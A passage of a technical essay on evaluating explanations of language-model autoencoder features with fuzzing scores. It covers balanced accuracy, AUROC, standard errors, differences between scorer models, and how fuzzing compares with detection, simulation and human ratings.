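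Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when the test set has as many wrongly marked items as correctly marked ones. Paulo and colleagues sometimes call their fuzzing results "accuracy", but they use 100 items of each kind, so the two scores are the same. Kurochkin and colleagues use up to 64 of each and, when one kind runs short, reduce the other to match. Discarded groups can make the numbers unequal, so it is safer to use the formula for balanced accuracy even when the test set starts out balanced.

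### Using probabilities in place of verdicts

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the scorer was. Paulo and colleagues point out that the probabilities a scorer assigns to its answer tokens could measure its certainty, and they expect this to improve the method. For each item, the program would read the probabilities of "1" and "0" at the item's place in the list and divide the probability of "1" by their sum.

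The program can use these ratings to compute an AUROC, which some papers call the AUC. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one correctly marked item and one wrongly marked item, in which the correctly marked item has the higher rating. A tie counts as half.

Suppose three correctly marked items have ratings of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40, and two wrongly marked items have ratings of 0.20 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, the scorer accepts one of the three correct items and rejects both wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.67. But every correct item has a higher rating than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. The balanced accuracy is lower only because the cut-off is too high for this scorer's ratings.

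Chen found a gap of this kind with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of text. On 50 GPT-2 features, Jev had an AUROC of 0.949 but a balanced accuracy of 0.797 at a cut-off of 0.5, which Chen had set before the run. Many of its errors were therefore due to the cut-off. The high AUROC is not evidence that the explanations were good, because the position and number of marks in these items reveal most of the answers.

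An AUROC computed from plain yes/no answers adds nothing. If every rating is either 1 or 0, a correctly marked item beats a wrongly marked one in a share $p_+p_-$ of the pairs, and the two tie in a share $p_+(1-p_-) + (1-p_+)p_-$. Counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUROC} = p_+p_- + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_+(1-p_-) + (1-p_+)p_-\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_+ + p_-)$$

which is balanced accuracy. So a paper that reports a fuzzing AUC should also say whether the scorer gave probabilities or verdicts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes its fuzzing judgements as binary. If the AUC comes directly from those, it differs from the usual fuzzing score mainly because it counts tokens, not whole items.

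The scorer writes its list of ratings in order, so each rating after the first depends partly on the ones before it. Sending one item per request avoids this, but requires sending the instructions and worked examples 100 times instead of 20. That would increase the input from 19,600 tokens per feature to roughly 76,000, before any savings from caching.

### How precise a single score is

A fuzzing score is an estimate from a limited number of items, and another draw of items would give a somewhat different number. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. If a scorer accepts each correctly marked item with probability $p_+$, independently of the others, the share it accepts out of $n_+$ items has a variance of $p_+(1-p_+)/n_+$. The rejection rate for $n_-$ wrongly marked items works the same way. Balanced accuracy is half the sum of the two rates, and halving a quantity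 divides its variance by four, so

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p_+(1-p_+)}{n_+} + \frac{p_-(1-p_-)}{n_-}}$$

If both rates are 0.76, the score is also 0.76, the median for Paulo and colleagues' explanations. With 100 items of each kind, the standard error is then ½ × √(0.1824/100 + 0.1824/100), or about 0.03. The table shows the standard error for the test sizes in use, with a rough 95 per cent range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

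| Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Standard error | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.030 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.038 | 0.69 to 0.83 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.056 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.107 | 0.55 to 0.97 |

The last row matches the size of Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 runs. A score of 0.76 from such a run could come from an explanation that is barely better than chance or from one that is nearly perfect. This range is approximate, because a rejection rate based on five items can take only six values. The five wrongly marked items account for 80 per cent of the variance. Adding 15 more of them would reduce the standard error from 0.107 to 0.068, while adding 15 more correctly marked items would reduce it only to 0.102.

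All of these figures assume that the items are independent, which is doubtful for several reasons. The scorer judges a group of items together, so misreading the explanation can affect the whole group. Windows from the same document may overlap or repeat the same phrases. The most important reason is probably that a feature is often active on the same few words. If half the correctly marked items have a mark on "return", the scorer's decision about whether "return" fits the explanation determines its answer on half of those items.

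Statisticians allow for this by using a smaller, effective number of items. If items come in groups of $m$ and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ items count as only $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Suppose the 100 correctly marked items consist of 20 words with five items each, and outcomes for the same word have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number is then about 33, and the standard error rises from 0.030 to 0.043.

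Paulo and colleagues' results for unrelated explanations also suggest that the simple formula underestimates the standard error. With 100 items of each kind and a scorer guessing at random, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.035, so the middle half of the scores would lie within about 0.024 of the median. The actual middle half ran from 0.45 to 0.57, roughly two and a half times as wide. Dependence between items could explain part of the extra spread. Some of it may also reflect real differences in fit, because an explanation written for one feature can happen to fit another feature's tokens slightly better or worse than chance.

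The bootstrap estimates the score's standard error by drawing many new samples from the existing items and recomputing the score for each sample. Because items from the same document or with the same marked word may be dependent, the program should draw all the items from a document, or all those with the same marked word, together.

### How much the scorer matters

The score also depends on the model that does the judging. Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three scorers, all models from 2024:

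| Scorer | Median fuzzing score | Middle half | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.81 | 0.70 |

The two larger models have the same median for fuzzing, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about nine times as much, at an estimated $6,200 per 100,000 features compared with $676. These figures show no gap between open and closed models for fuzzing at 70 billion parameters, whereas EleutherAI's 2024 post had earlier described open models as somewhat worse than closed ones at evaluating explanations.

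The result for the smallest model needs some caution, because a separate comparison in the same paper, with Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer, has exactly the same medians and interquartile ranges for both fuzzing and detection. The six matching numbers could be a coincidence, or one set of results may appear twice. A small scorer plausibly does worse either way, but the size of the drop is less certain.

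Chen's data include slightly newer scorers. On 500 GPT-2 features, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.812. On another 50 features, the older Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest mean at 0.858, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.841 and Llama 3.1 70B at 0.790. The difference between the two Gemini models is too small to rank them, since each mean has a standard error of about 0.011 from the choice of items alone. Both lead Llama more clearly, mostly because they accept more of the correctly marked items. The ranking applies only to this test set, because the marks in its items reveal so much.

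None of these comparisons includes a model from 2026. The closest evidence on current models concerns two other scores for feature explanations. In *From Input to Output* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol judged explanations of 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged, without seeing the earlier verdicts. The two models agreed on whether an explanation passed in 87.1 per cent of cases for one score and 80.4 per cent for the other. That is less agreement than it seems, because two judges who each passed 80 per cent of explanations at random would agree 68 per cent of the time. Strong current models can therefore disagree about a substantial minority of explanations, and they may also do so when scoring by fuzzing.

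A difference of 0.05 between two studies may thus be due entirely to their choice of scorer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* avoids this within its own experiments by using Gemini Flash for all the scoring while varying the explainer. Someone who has to change scorers midway can measure the shift directly by using the new model to rescore a few hundred of the old explanations on their original items.

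## What marking tokens adds to asking about contexts

Running detection on the same feature helps narrow down what is wrong with an explanation when its fuzzing score is low. Detection depends mainly on whether the explanation describes the right contexts, while fuzzing depends more on whether it identifies the right tokens. Even a high fuzzing score doesn't show that the explanation is complete. By Paulo and colleagues' estimates, both tests together cost about $1,260 per 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, roughly a third of the price of the cheaper form of simulation.

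### Reading the two scores together

The table gives the likeliest fault for each combination of scores, with the fuzzing score first in each example.

| | High detection | Low detection |
|---|---|---|
| High fuzzing | The explanation fits the tokens and the contexts, though it may still be too broad in ways that random text doesn't reveal. Example: "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" (0.95 and 0.93) | Token-only: the explanation gives the right kind of word but not the contexts in which that word activates the feature. Example: linking verbs (0.90 and 0.43) |
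| Low fuzzing | Whole-context: the explanation gives the subject of the passage but not the active words | The explanation is wrong or vague, or the feature has no simple pattern in the text it reads. Example: words near prepositions and articles (0.57 and 0.54) |

"High" and "low" are relative to other scores produced the same way. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the pipeline's explanations had a median score of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Only a quarter of unrelated explanations scored above 0.57 on fuzzing, and only a quarter scored above 0.58 on detection. By that standard, a score below 0.58 is low and one above 0.75 is high. A feature that scores 0.66 on both tests doesn't clearly belong in any cell.

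The gap between the two scores also has to be larger than the noise. With 100 items of each kind, the standard error is at least 0.03 for each score and at least 0.04 for the difference between them, so a gap of less than about 0.08 could be chance. Kurochkin and colleagues explained one feature, active on phrases such as "said in an", as structural elements in discourse. It scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. This suggests the whole-context cell, but with at most 64 items of each kind, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. A second draw of items is a sensible check before acting on a gap of this size, especially as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found fuzzing less repeatable than detection overall.

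A feature may have a clear pattern even if its explanation scores low on both tests, as the example in the bottom right cell shows. Given examples from the feature's whole activation range, the explainer wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. Given only the strongest examples, it described the feature as responding to food and events involving food, and that explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. For "buffer", however, the strongest examples gave the worse explanation. Neither way of choosing examples is always better, so when both scores are low, it is worth generating a second explanation from a different selection.

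A researcher can get more detail by giving the scorer each window once with marks and once without, then counting the four combinations of answers. EleutherAI did this in 2024 for three GPT-2 features, with 1,000 examples each. If the scorer accepts an activating window with marks but rejects it without them, the explanation fits the active word but doesn't help the scorer recognise the context.

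### Linking verbs, a token-only explanation

The clearest published case is a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The pipeline's explanation was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal or descriptive tone. This explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

Paulo and colleagues give two typical activating sentences. One begins "This «is needed» because Magento", and the other reads "For instance, this «is» technically correct syntax". With the marks in place, the scorer accepted both. The marked words include "is", the most common linking verb in English, so the explanation supported accepting them. Without the marks, the scorer classified both as non-activating.

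The scorer also made the opposite mistake, accepting two texts in which the feature is zero throughout. One ends "larger issues down the road is better in the long run", and in the other a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force". The scorer applied the explanation reasonably, but the explanation was too broad. The first text contains "is" followed by a description, as the explanation requires, and the second arguably links the research to additional information in a formal tone.

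The score of 0.43 is below chance. If $p$ is the share of activating contexts that the scorer accepts and $f$ is the share of non-activating contexts that it wrongly accepts, balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(p + 1 - f\right) = 0.43, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p - f = -0.14$$

The scorer accepted activating contexts 14 percentage points less often than non-activating ones, which gives a detection score of 0.43. An explanation with no information about contexts might score close to this, since about a quarter of unrelated explanations have detection scores below 0.45. The low score therefore doesn't have to mean that the explanation misled the scorer.

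The fuzzing score could be so much higher because a random mark rarely falls on a linking verb, even though most passages contain one. Suppose each token independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being a linking verb, and each window has 32 tokens. A single random mark then lands on a linking verb in 5 per cent of wrongly marked items, but an unmarked window contains at least one linking verb with probability 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent. A scorer that applied the explanation literally would reject 95 per cent of the negatives in fuzzing but only 19 per cent in detection.

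The same calculation works for other kinds of word. Let $q$ be the share of tokens in non-activating text that fit the explanation, and assume that the scorer accepts every positive item. With one mark per item,

$$\text{fuzzing} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \text{detection} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1-q)^{32}\right]$$

| Share of tokens that fit the explanation | Fuzzing score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
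| 0.1 per cent | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| 1 per cent | 0.995 | 0.862 |
| 5 per cent | 0.975 | 0.597 |
| 20 per cent | 0.900 | 0.500 |

Even an explanation that fits a fifth of all tokens can score 0.9 on fuzzing. More random marks per item would raise the score further. Moving the wrong marks into activating contexts, as EleutherAI did in 2024, wouldn't help much here, because few of the inactive words in those contexts are linking verbs either.

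In this simple model, the scorer accepts every activating context, so detection never falls below 0.5. The real scorer rejected some of them. Accepting every text with a linking verb isn't very informative when most texts contain one, so the scorer may have looked for something else, such as the formal tone in the second half of the explanation. If so, it relied on the part of the explanation that fitted the feature worst.

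Reading the two scores together fails when the word is rare, as in EleutherAI's example of "stop". A token-only explanation then scores well on both tests and falls in the top left cell of the table. Paulo and colleagues therefore expect the gap between fuzzing and detection to be widest when the tokens are common.

The remedy for both rare and common words is to mark the explanation's word in a window where the feature is inactive. For the linking-verb feature, one such item would be "larger issues down the road «is» better in the long run". The right answer is no, but a scorer relying on the explanation would probably say yes. A set of such items would lower the fuzzing score and might also suggest a better explanation. In both printed activating sentences, for instance, the verb comes directly after "this". Two sentences are too few to establish a pattern, but the same items could test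 the hypothesis "forms of 'to be' after 'this'".

### How closely the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations in several ways to measure how often the tests agree. The explanations described features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, in the autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer. Each feature had the usual 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did the fuzzing, detection and simulation.

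The study also included two scores that take less compute and use no marks. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each context into vectors, then checks whether activating contexts lie closer to the explanation than non-activating ones. Surprisal scoring checks whether a language model predicts activating contexts better when they follow the explanation than when they follow a stock phrase.

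The figures below are Spearman correlations, which compare how two scores rank the explanations. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Fuzzing and simulation, which depend on individual tokens, rank explanations similarly. Detection's rankings are closer to those of the two other scores that treat a context as a whole. By Pearson correlation, however, fuzzing is about as strongly correlated with detection as with simulation (0.74 for each), while the correlation between detection and simulation is 0.46.

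These figures allow a rough estimate of what fuzzing adds to detection. A partial correlation measures how far two scores still move together among explanations that have the same value on a third. For fuzzing and simulation, with detection held fixed, it is

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.73 \times 0.44}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.73^2)(1 - 0.44^2)}} \approx 0.70$$

Among explanations with equal detection scores, those with better fuzzing scores still tend to do considerably better on simulation. With fuzzing held fixed, however, better detection scores tend to go with somewhat worse simulation scores (the partial correlation is about −0.24). A researcher who wants a substitute for simulation that takes less compute therefore gains little from adding detection to fuzzing. Detection is still worth running because it provides information about contexts that simulation largely misses.

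Simulation scores are an imperfect measure of an explanation's quality, though, and Llama did the judging in all three tests. If it misunderstood an explanation, all three scores would fall together, which would raise the correlations. Fuzzing still correlated more strongly with simulation than detection did when Paulo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator for a smaller set of 100 features. Simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection from 0.31 to 0.38.

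EleutherAI's earlier post, from 2024, reported no correlation between fuzzing and detection for explanations written from randomly sampled examples of GPT-2 features. The change in test items may explain much of the difference. In 2024 the wrong marks were in activating contexts, and the scorer largely failed to reject them, so the fuzzing scores may have been mostly noise. In the later study the wrongly marked items were apparently non-activating contexts, as in detection. A scorer could then reject many negatives by topic in both tests, and the scores would agree partly because the items were so similar. The correlation of 0.73 may therefore overstate how closely the original form of fuzzing follows detection.

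### What the human raters judged

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgements of 81 explanations. The raters saw an explanation with a context, and chose one of four options:

1. The explanation has nothing to do with the text.
2. It has a loose connection with the text.
3. What it describes does occur in the text, but something is missing.
4. It accounts for which tokens are active.

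Each feature's human score was its average over at least five of the 700 contexts. The Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was much lower for surprisal scoring (0.34) and embedding scoring (0.32).

The rating scale may favour fuzzing. The top option is about the active tokens, so a careful rater has to compare the explanation with those tokens, as the scorer does on a correctly marked item. An explanation that describes only the passage would probably get a 3. The linking-verb explanation would probably get a 4 on "this is technically correct syntax", because "is" does link a subject to a description. This explanation got a low detection score because it also fits many texts where the feature is at zero, but none of the rating options lets a rater record that fault.

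Fuzzing's lead over detection is also small for a study of 81 explanations. If the two scores were as closely related among these explanations as among the 800, the difference of 0.10 would be about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance. The study gives good evidence that fuzzing scores track human judgements of whether an explanation fits the active tokens, but much weaker evidence that fuzzing is the better test of an explanation overall.

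A later comparison avoided the rating scale by leaving out the explanations. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, a person sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. They did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and picked correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. They then compared their accuracy on each feature with its fuzzing and detection F1 scores, which combine the share of positives that the scorer accepts with the share of accepted items that are positive.

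Human accuracy correlated more strongly with fuzzing (Pearson correlation 0.69) than with detection (0.50). This gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance. Fuzzing and detection correlated with each other at 0.71, close to the figure for the 800 explanations.

But the intruder task, like fuzzing, marks tokens. The four activating texts had delimiters around their active tokens, and the intruder had them around random tokens. A person could often find the intruder because its marked words didn't belong with the others, much as a fuzzing scorer rejects a mark on an irrelevant word. Detection gives the scorer no marks. A fairer comparison would include an intruder task without delimiters, to see whether detection then came closer to the human results.

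### Judging marks and placing them

Judging whether the right tokens are marked is easier than choosing which tokens to mark, especially when an explanation describes a long stretch of text but the feature is active on only a small part of it.

For example, the feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. It comes from the same layer of Gemma 2 9B as the linking-verb feature.

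A small invented case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a 32-token window contains a web address of 15 tokens, and the feature is active only on the token for the question mark. A simulator that relies on the explanation has no reason to prefer one part of the address, so it predicts the same activation for all 15 tokens and zero for the other 17. The correlation between these predictions and the real activations is

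$$\frac{1 \times 17}{\sqrt{15 \times 17 \times 1 \times 31}} \approx 0.19$$

With this explanation, the simulator finds the right web address, but 14 wrong tokens still lower the correlation to 0.19. The same explanation can score almost perfectly in fuzzing, because the scorer accepts the marked "?" as part of a web address and rejects a marked word in an unrelated passage.

Moving the wrong marks into the activating window would make the test only somewhat harder. Of the 31 inactive tokens in the invented window, 14 belong to the address. A random mark would land on one of these 45 per cent of the time, and the scorer would wrongly accept it. If the scorer got everything else right, its balanced accuracy would be 0.77, still slightly above the median for Paulo and colleagues' explanations. The score would fall to 0.5, showing that the explanation doesn't identify the active part, only if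 the wrong marks were all inside the address. When an explanation describes something longer than a word or two, such as an address, a quotation or a line of code, it is therefore worth adding items with the marks on the wrong part of it.

Fuzzing also does not measure how strongly the feature activates. Zhang and Wang raise this objection to any test of whether a feature fired. In the phrase "said in an", the scorer would treat marks on "said" and "an" as equally good evidence, although the feature activates five times as strongly on "an".

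### Features better described by their effects

Some features get low scores on both tests because their pattern is in which tokens they make the language model more likely to write next. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a family of open language models. This feature is active on a mixture of function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer at first found no pattern in them. But the tokens it makes more likely include "her", "she" and "herself". EleutherAI prefers the explanation that the feature promotes gendered pronouns.

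That explanation would be hard to use in a fuzzing test. Suppose the scorer is given "The nurse smiled «and»". Since "and" isn't a gendered pronoun, a scorer that looks for a match will reject the item. To answer correctly, it would have to predict whether Pythia was about to make "she" or "her" more likely. The explanation could therefore be correct and still score near 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues call these output features and developed a separate test for them, intervention scoring. They artificially increase the feature's activation while the language model continues a prompt by up to eight tokens. The explanation for this test comes from the feature's effects, because the explainer sees which next tokens became more likely. A scorer then reads the continuation and assigns a probability to the explanation. The intervention score is the average gain over an unaltered continuation:

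$$S = \text{average of}\,\left[\log p(\text{explanation} \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(\text{explanation} \mid \text{unaltered text})\right]$$

If the alteration raised the explanation's probability from 0.001 to 0.004 on every prompt, the score would be log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough alteration can make almost any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to produce the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features only when the alterations were equally strong, measured by how far they shifted the model's next-token probabilities.

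In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features with low fuzzing scores were, on average, somewhat easier to explain by their effects. One feature in that layer had a detection score of only 0.6 but reliably led the model to produce words about reputation. Two controls, randomly initialised autoencoders and explanations shuffled between features, had lower intervention scores than the real features with their own explanations.

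The correlation is too weak to classify an individual feature. A low fuzzing score can still come from a poor explanation, an unsuitable scorer or a feature with no clear meaning. The correlation also varied by layer. There was little in early layers, because nearly all intervention scores there were small, and little in layer 41, for reasons Paulo and colleagues couldn't identify. If a feature in a late layer has two low scores, an easy next step is to list the tokens it promotes most. If they share an obvious theme, as "her", "she" and "herself" do, an explanation of the feature's effects is probably better, and fuzzing is the wrong test for that kind of explanation.

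## How explanations of the whole context fare

An explanation such as "text about food" gives the topic of a passage but not the tokens on which the feature is active. Its fuzzing score can range from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), depending on where the researcher puts the wrong marks.

### One explanation, three scores

Suppose a feature is active on a few tokens of every passage about food and nowhere else. A scorer given the explanation "text about food" recognises such passages without error, but the explanation doesn't specify which of their tokens activate the feature. The scorer therefore accepts any marks in a passage about food and rejects any marks elsewhere.

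This scorer accepts every correctly marked item, because all of those are about food. It also accepts every wrongly marked item in an activating context, but rejects every one in a non-activating context. If $m$ is the share of wrongly marked items that are activating contexts, its rejection rate is $1-m$, and

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1 - m)\right] = 1 - \frac{m}{2}$$

| Where the wrong marks are | $m$ | Score | Who uses this recipe |
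|---|---|---|---|
| Activating contexts only | 1 | 0.50 | EleutherAI in 2024, delphi's "active" setting |
| Half in each kind of context | 0.5 | 0.75 | Kurochkin and colleagues |
| Non-activating contexts only | 0 | 1.00 | Neuronpedia, delphi's default setting |

Whether fuzzing measures localisation therefore depends on which contexts contain the wrong marks. If only non-activating contexts do, the scorer can judge every example correctly from the topic alone, as it can in detection. Scores on the even mixture are easy to misread, because an explanation that doesn't locate anything can get 0.75, which looks respectable.

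A wrong claim about tokens, by contrast, lowers the score under every recipe. If the explanation were "the word 'soup' in text about food" and the feature were active on "leftovers", the scorer would reject the correct marks no matter where the wrong marks were placed. So when all the wrong marks are in non-activating contexts, an explanation that leaves out the tokens can be safer than one that tries to name them.

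The formula extends to scorers that make mistakes about the topic. Let $D$ be the detection score, and assume that adding marks doesn't change which passages the scorer accepts. An explanation with no information about tokens should then have a fuzzing score of

$$F_0 = (1-m)\,D + \frac{m}{2}$$

This is a weighted average of the detection score and chance. A fuzzing score clearly above $F_0$ suggests that the explanation helped the scorer judge the marks.

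The explanation of the "said in an" feature probably helped with the marks, perhaps because it mentions speech attribution and prepositional phrases. It resembled a whole-context explanation in scoring lower on fuzzing (0.76) than on detection (0.84). But Kurochkin and colleagues used the even mixture, so the baseline is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.25 = 0.67, and the fuzzing score is 0.09 above that, or about two standard errors.

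When all the wrong marks are in non-activating contexts, the baseline equals the detection score. A whole-context explanation can then score as high on both detection and fuzzing as an explanation that fits both the contexts and the tokens. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher has to put wrong marks in activating contexts.

### Guessing the word from the topic

Real scorers don't accept every mark in a passage on the right topic, because the prompt tells them to check each marked token. Suppose a scorer has the explanation "text about food" and receives these two invented items:

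> She packed the «leftovers» into a glass box.
>
> She packed «the» leftovers into a glass box.

The scorer will probably accept the example with "leftovers" marked and reject the one with "the" marked, since only "leftovers" is related to food. If the feature is active on food words, both answers are right, but the explanation didn't specify food words, so the scorer had to guess that from the topic.

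The effect on the score depends on where the feature is active. Let $g$ be the share of correctly marked items with the mark on a food word, and $h$ the share of wrongly marked items with the mark on a food word. If all the wrong marks are in activating contexts, a scorer that accepts only food words gets

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(g + 1 - h\right)$$

The values of $g$ and $h$ below are invented.

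| In text about food, the feature is active on | $g$ | $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly food words | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Food words and other words equally | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| The full stop at the end of each sentence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

All three rows use the same explanation, scorer and recipe. An explanation can therefore score high without identifying which tokens activate the feature, even when every wrong mark is in an activating context.

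One defence of such scores is that a person who read "text about food" would make the same guess. If the scorer stands in for a human reader, it seems reasonable to credit the explanation with what a reader could infer from it. However, how much credit it gets depends on how readily the particular scorer guesses, and the guess is right only when the feature is active on the tokens a reader would expect.

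A scorer guessing from the topic also can't tell one food word from another. Suppose the feature is active on "leftovers" but not on "soup". In "She had the leftovers with some «soup»", a scorer given the explanation "text about food" would probably accept the mark, whereas one given "words for uneaten food" could reject it. A researcher can test whether an explanation allows this distinction by placing wrong marks on other words that belong to the topic.

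### The food feature in Gemma 2 9B

The feature that Paulo and colleagues explained once in terms of food and once in terms of prepositions is a real case of this kind. It is feature 293 in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, and its two explanations had these scores:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Explanation, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | Descriptions of food or of events involving food, often mentioning leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
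| Whole activation range | Tokens before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The explanation that describes passages did far better on the token-level test than the explanation that describes tokens. The token description is so broad that it gives the scorer little reason to reject anything, since most words in English are near a preposition, an article or a word for quantity. If the scorer accepted every correctly marked item, a fuzzing score of 0.57 would mean that it also accepted 86 per cent of the wrongly marked ones.

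The food description's high score is harder to interpret because Paulo and colleagues don't specify which contexts the wrong marks were in. Given a detection score of 0.89, an explanation with no information about tokens should score 0.50 on fuzzing if the wrong marks were all in activating contexts, 0.89 if they were all in non-activating contexts, and about 0.70 if they were split evenly between the two. The reported fuzzing score of 0.89 matches the figure for non-activating contexts, which agrees with the other signs that the paper used them.

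But the match doesn't settle the question. The full explanation also mentions eating, serving and storing food, the amount of food and the pleasure people take in it. A scorer could use that list to choose between words, so the explanation might also have scored well if the wrong marks had been in activating contexts. The case shows that a description of passages can get a high fuzzing score, but it isn't evidence that the description locates the active tokens. Rescoring both printed explanations with delphi's "active" setting would test this directly.

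### Features that are active across a passage

For some features, the topic is nearly a complete explanation. If a feature is active on almost every token of a recipe, the explanation "text about food" omits only how many of the tokens activate it.

Fuzzing is awkward for features that are active on most of a context. Suppose a feature is active on 28 of the 32 tokens in a typical window. EleutherAI's 2024 recipe gives each wrongly marked item the average number of marks, but only four inactive tokens are available to mark. The researcher can use fewer wrong marks, which lets the scorer spot the wrong items by counting, or move the marks to non-activating contexts, which makes the test much like detection. A marking threshold can reduce the number of marks, but it may also break up the marked stretch, so that the scorer has to decide whether «and the» fits an explanation about food.

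Features spread over many tokens do tend to score lower. Kurochkin and colleagues measured the spread in two ways. The multitoken ratio is the share of a text's tokens on which the feature is active, averaged over the texts collected for that feature. Token entropy measures how evenly a feature's activations are spread over different tokens:

$$\text{token entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of activations on token $i$. A feature that is active only on "return" has an entropy of 0, and one that is active equally often on 20 different words has an entropy of log 20, or about 3. Both measures had a notable negative correlation with the interpretability scores.

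Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar pattern in *Automating interpretability with agents*, for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's activations that fall on its most common token. For each feature they took the best explanation from delphi, an AI agent and human experts. Each score below is the average of the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

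| Share of activations on the most common token | Features | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 0.79 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 0.77 |

Neither result proves that fuzzing is unfair to these features. Spread-out features may be harder to explain, and the scores in both studies include detection, which doesn't mark tokens. A feature with low token concentration could also be active only once per passage, on a different word each time, rather than across the whole passage.

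A related problem is that a feature can be active on a full stop because of what the whole sentence was about. For such a feature, the item "We ate the leftovers cold«.»" is correctly marked. A scorer given the explanation "text about food" may reject it, because a full stop isn't about food, and accept a wrong mark on "leftovers". The explanation then scores below chance, as in the last row of the earlier table, even though it describes the information correctly.

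Such a score is arguably unfair, because the explanation is true and may be all a user needs. Someone who wants to find documents about food, for example, doesn't care whether the feature is active on the nouns or the full stops. A low fuzzing score could lead that person to discard a useful explanation.

A feature has a separate activation at every token, so an explanation of when it is active should include which tokens it activates on. This usually takes only a few more words, as in "the full stop after a sentence about food" or "nearly every word in text about food". Without them, a reader would make wrong predictions about individual tokens, which is the kind of failure fuzzing is meant to detect.

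The reply is convincing for the full stop, because the longer explanation would let the scorer accept the right mark and reject the wrong one. It is less convincing for a feature that is active on almost every token in a passage, because the passage has too few inactive tokens to test the added words. For such features, the detection score and the share of tokens on which the feature is active are more informative.

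The reply doesn't apply to features that have no activation at individual tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained autoencoders on a language model's internal numbers, averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Each feature has one activation per chunk, so there is no particular token to mark.

They scored these explanations on complete contexts of 128 tokens. For each feature, a judge compared the explanation with four active and four inactive contexts. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active contexts it matched ($r^+$) and the share of inactive ones it rejected ($r^-$):

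$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A judge that accepted every context would score 0 by this formula and 0.5 by balanced accuracy. A judge that accepted all four active contexts and rejected two of the inactive ones would score 0.67 by this formula and 0.75 by balanced accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how many features represent a concept that goes beyond a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern. A feature passed if at least six of ten strongly activating contexts, all from different documents, shared such a concept. Of 1,000 randomly chosen features, 34.8 per cent passed in one of the chunk-level autoencoders and 17.2 per cent in a standard token-level one. Even a standard autoencoder may therefore contain many features whose explanations need to describe meaning or context, although a feature can pass this test without being active throughout a passage.

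### Separate parts for the tokens and the context

One remedy is to make the explainer describe the tokens first and add the context afterwards. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, developed a small formal language that works this way. It has three basic elements:

- A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
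- A field matches words related in meaning, such as "red" and "blue" for the field of colours.

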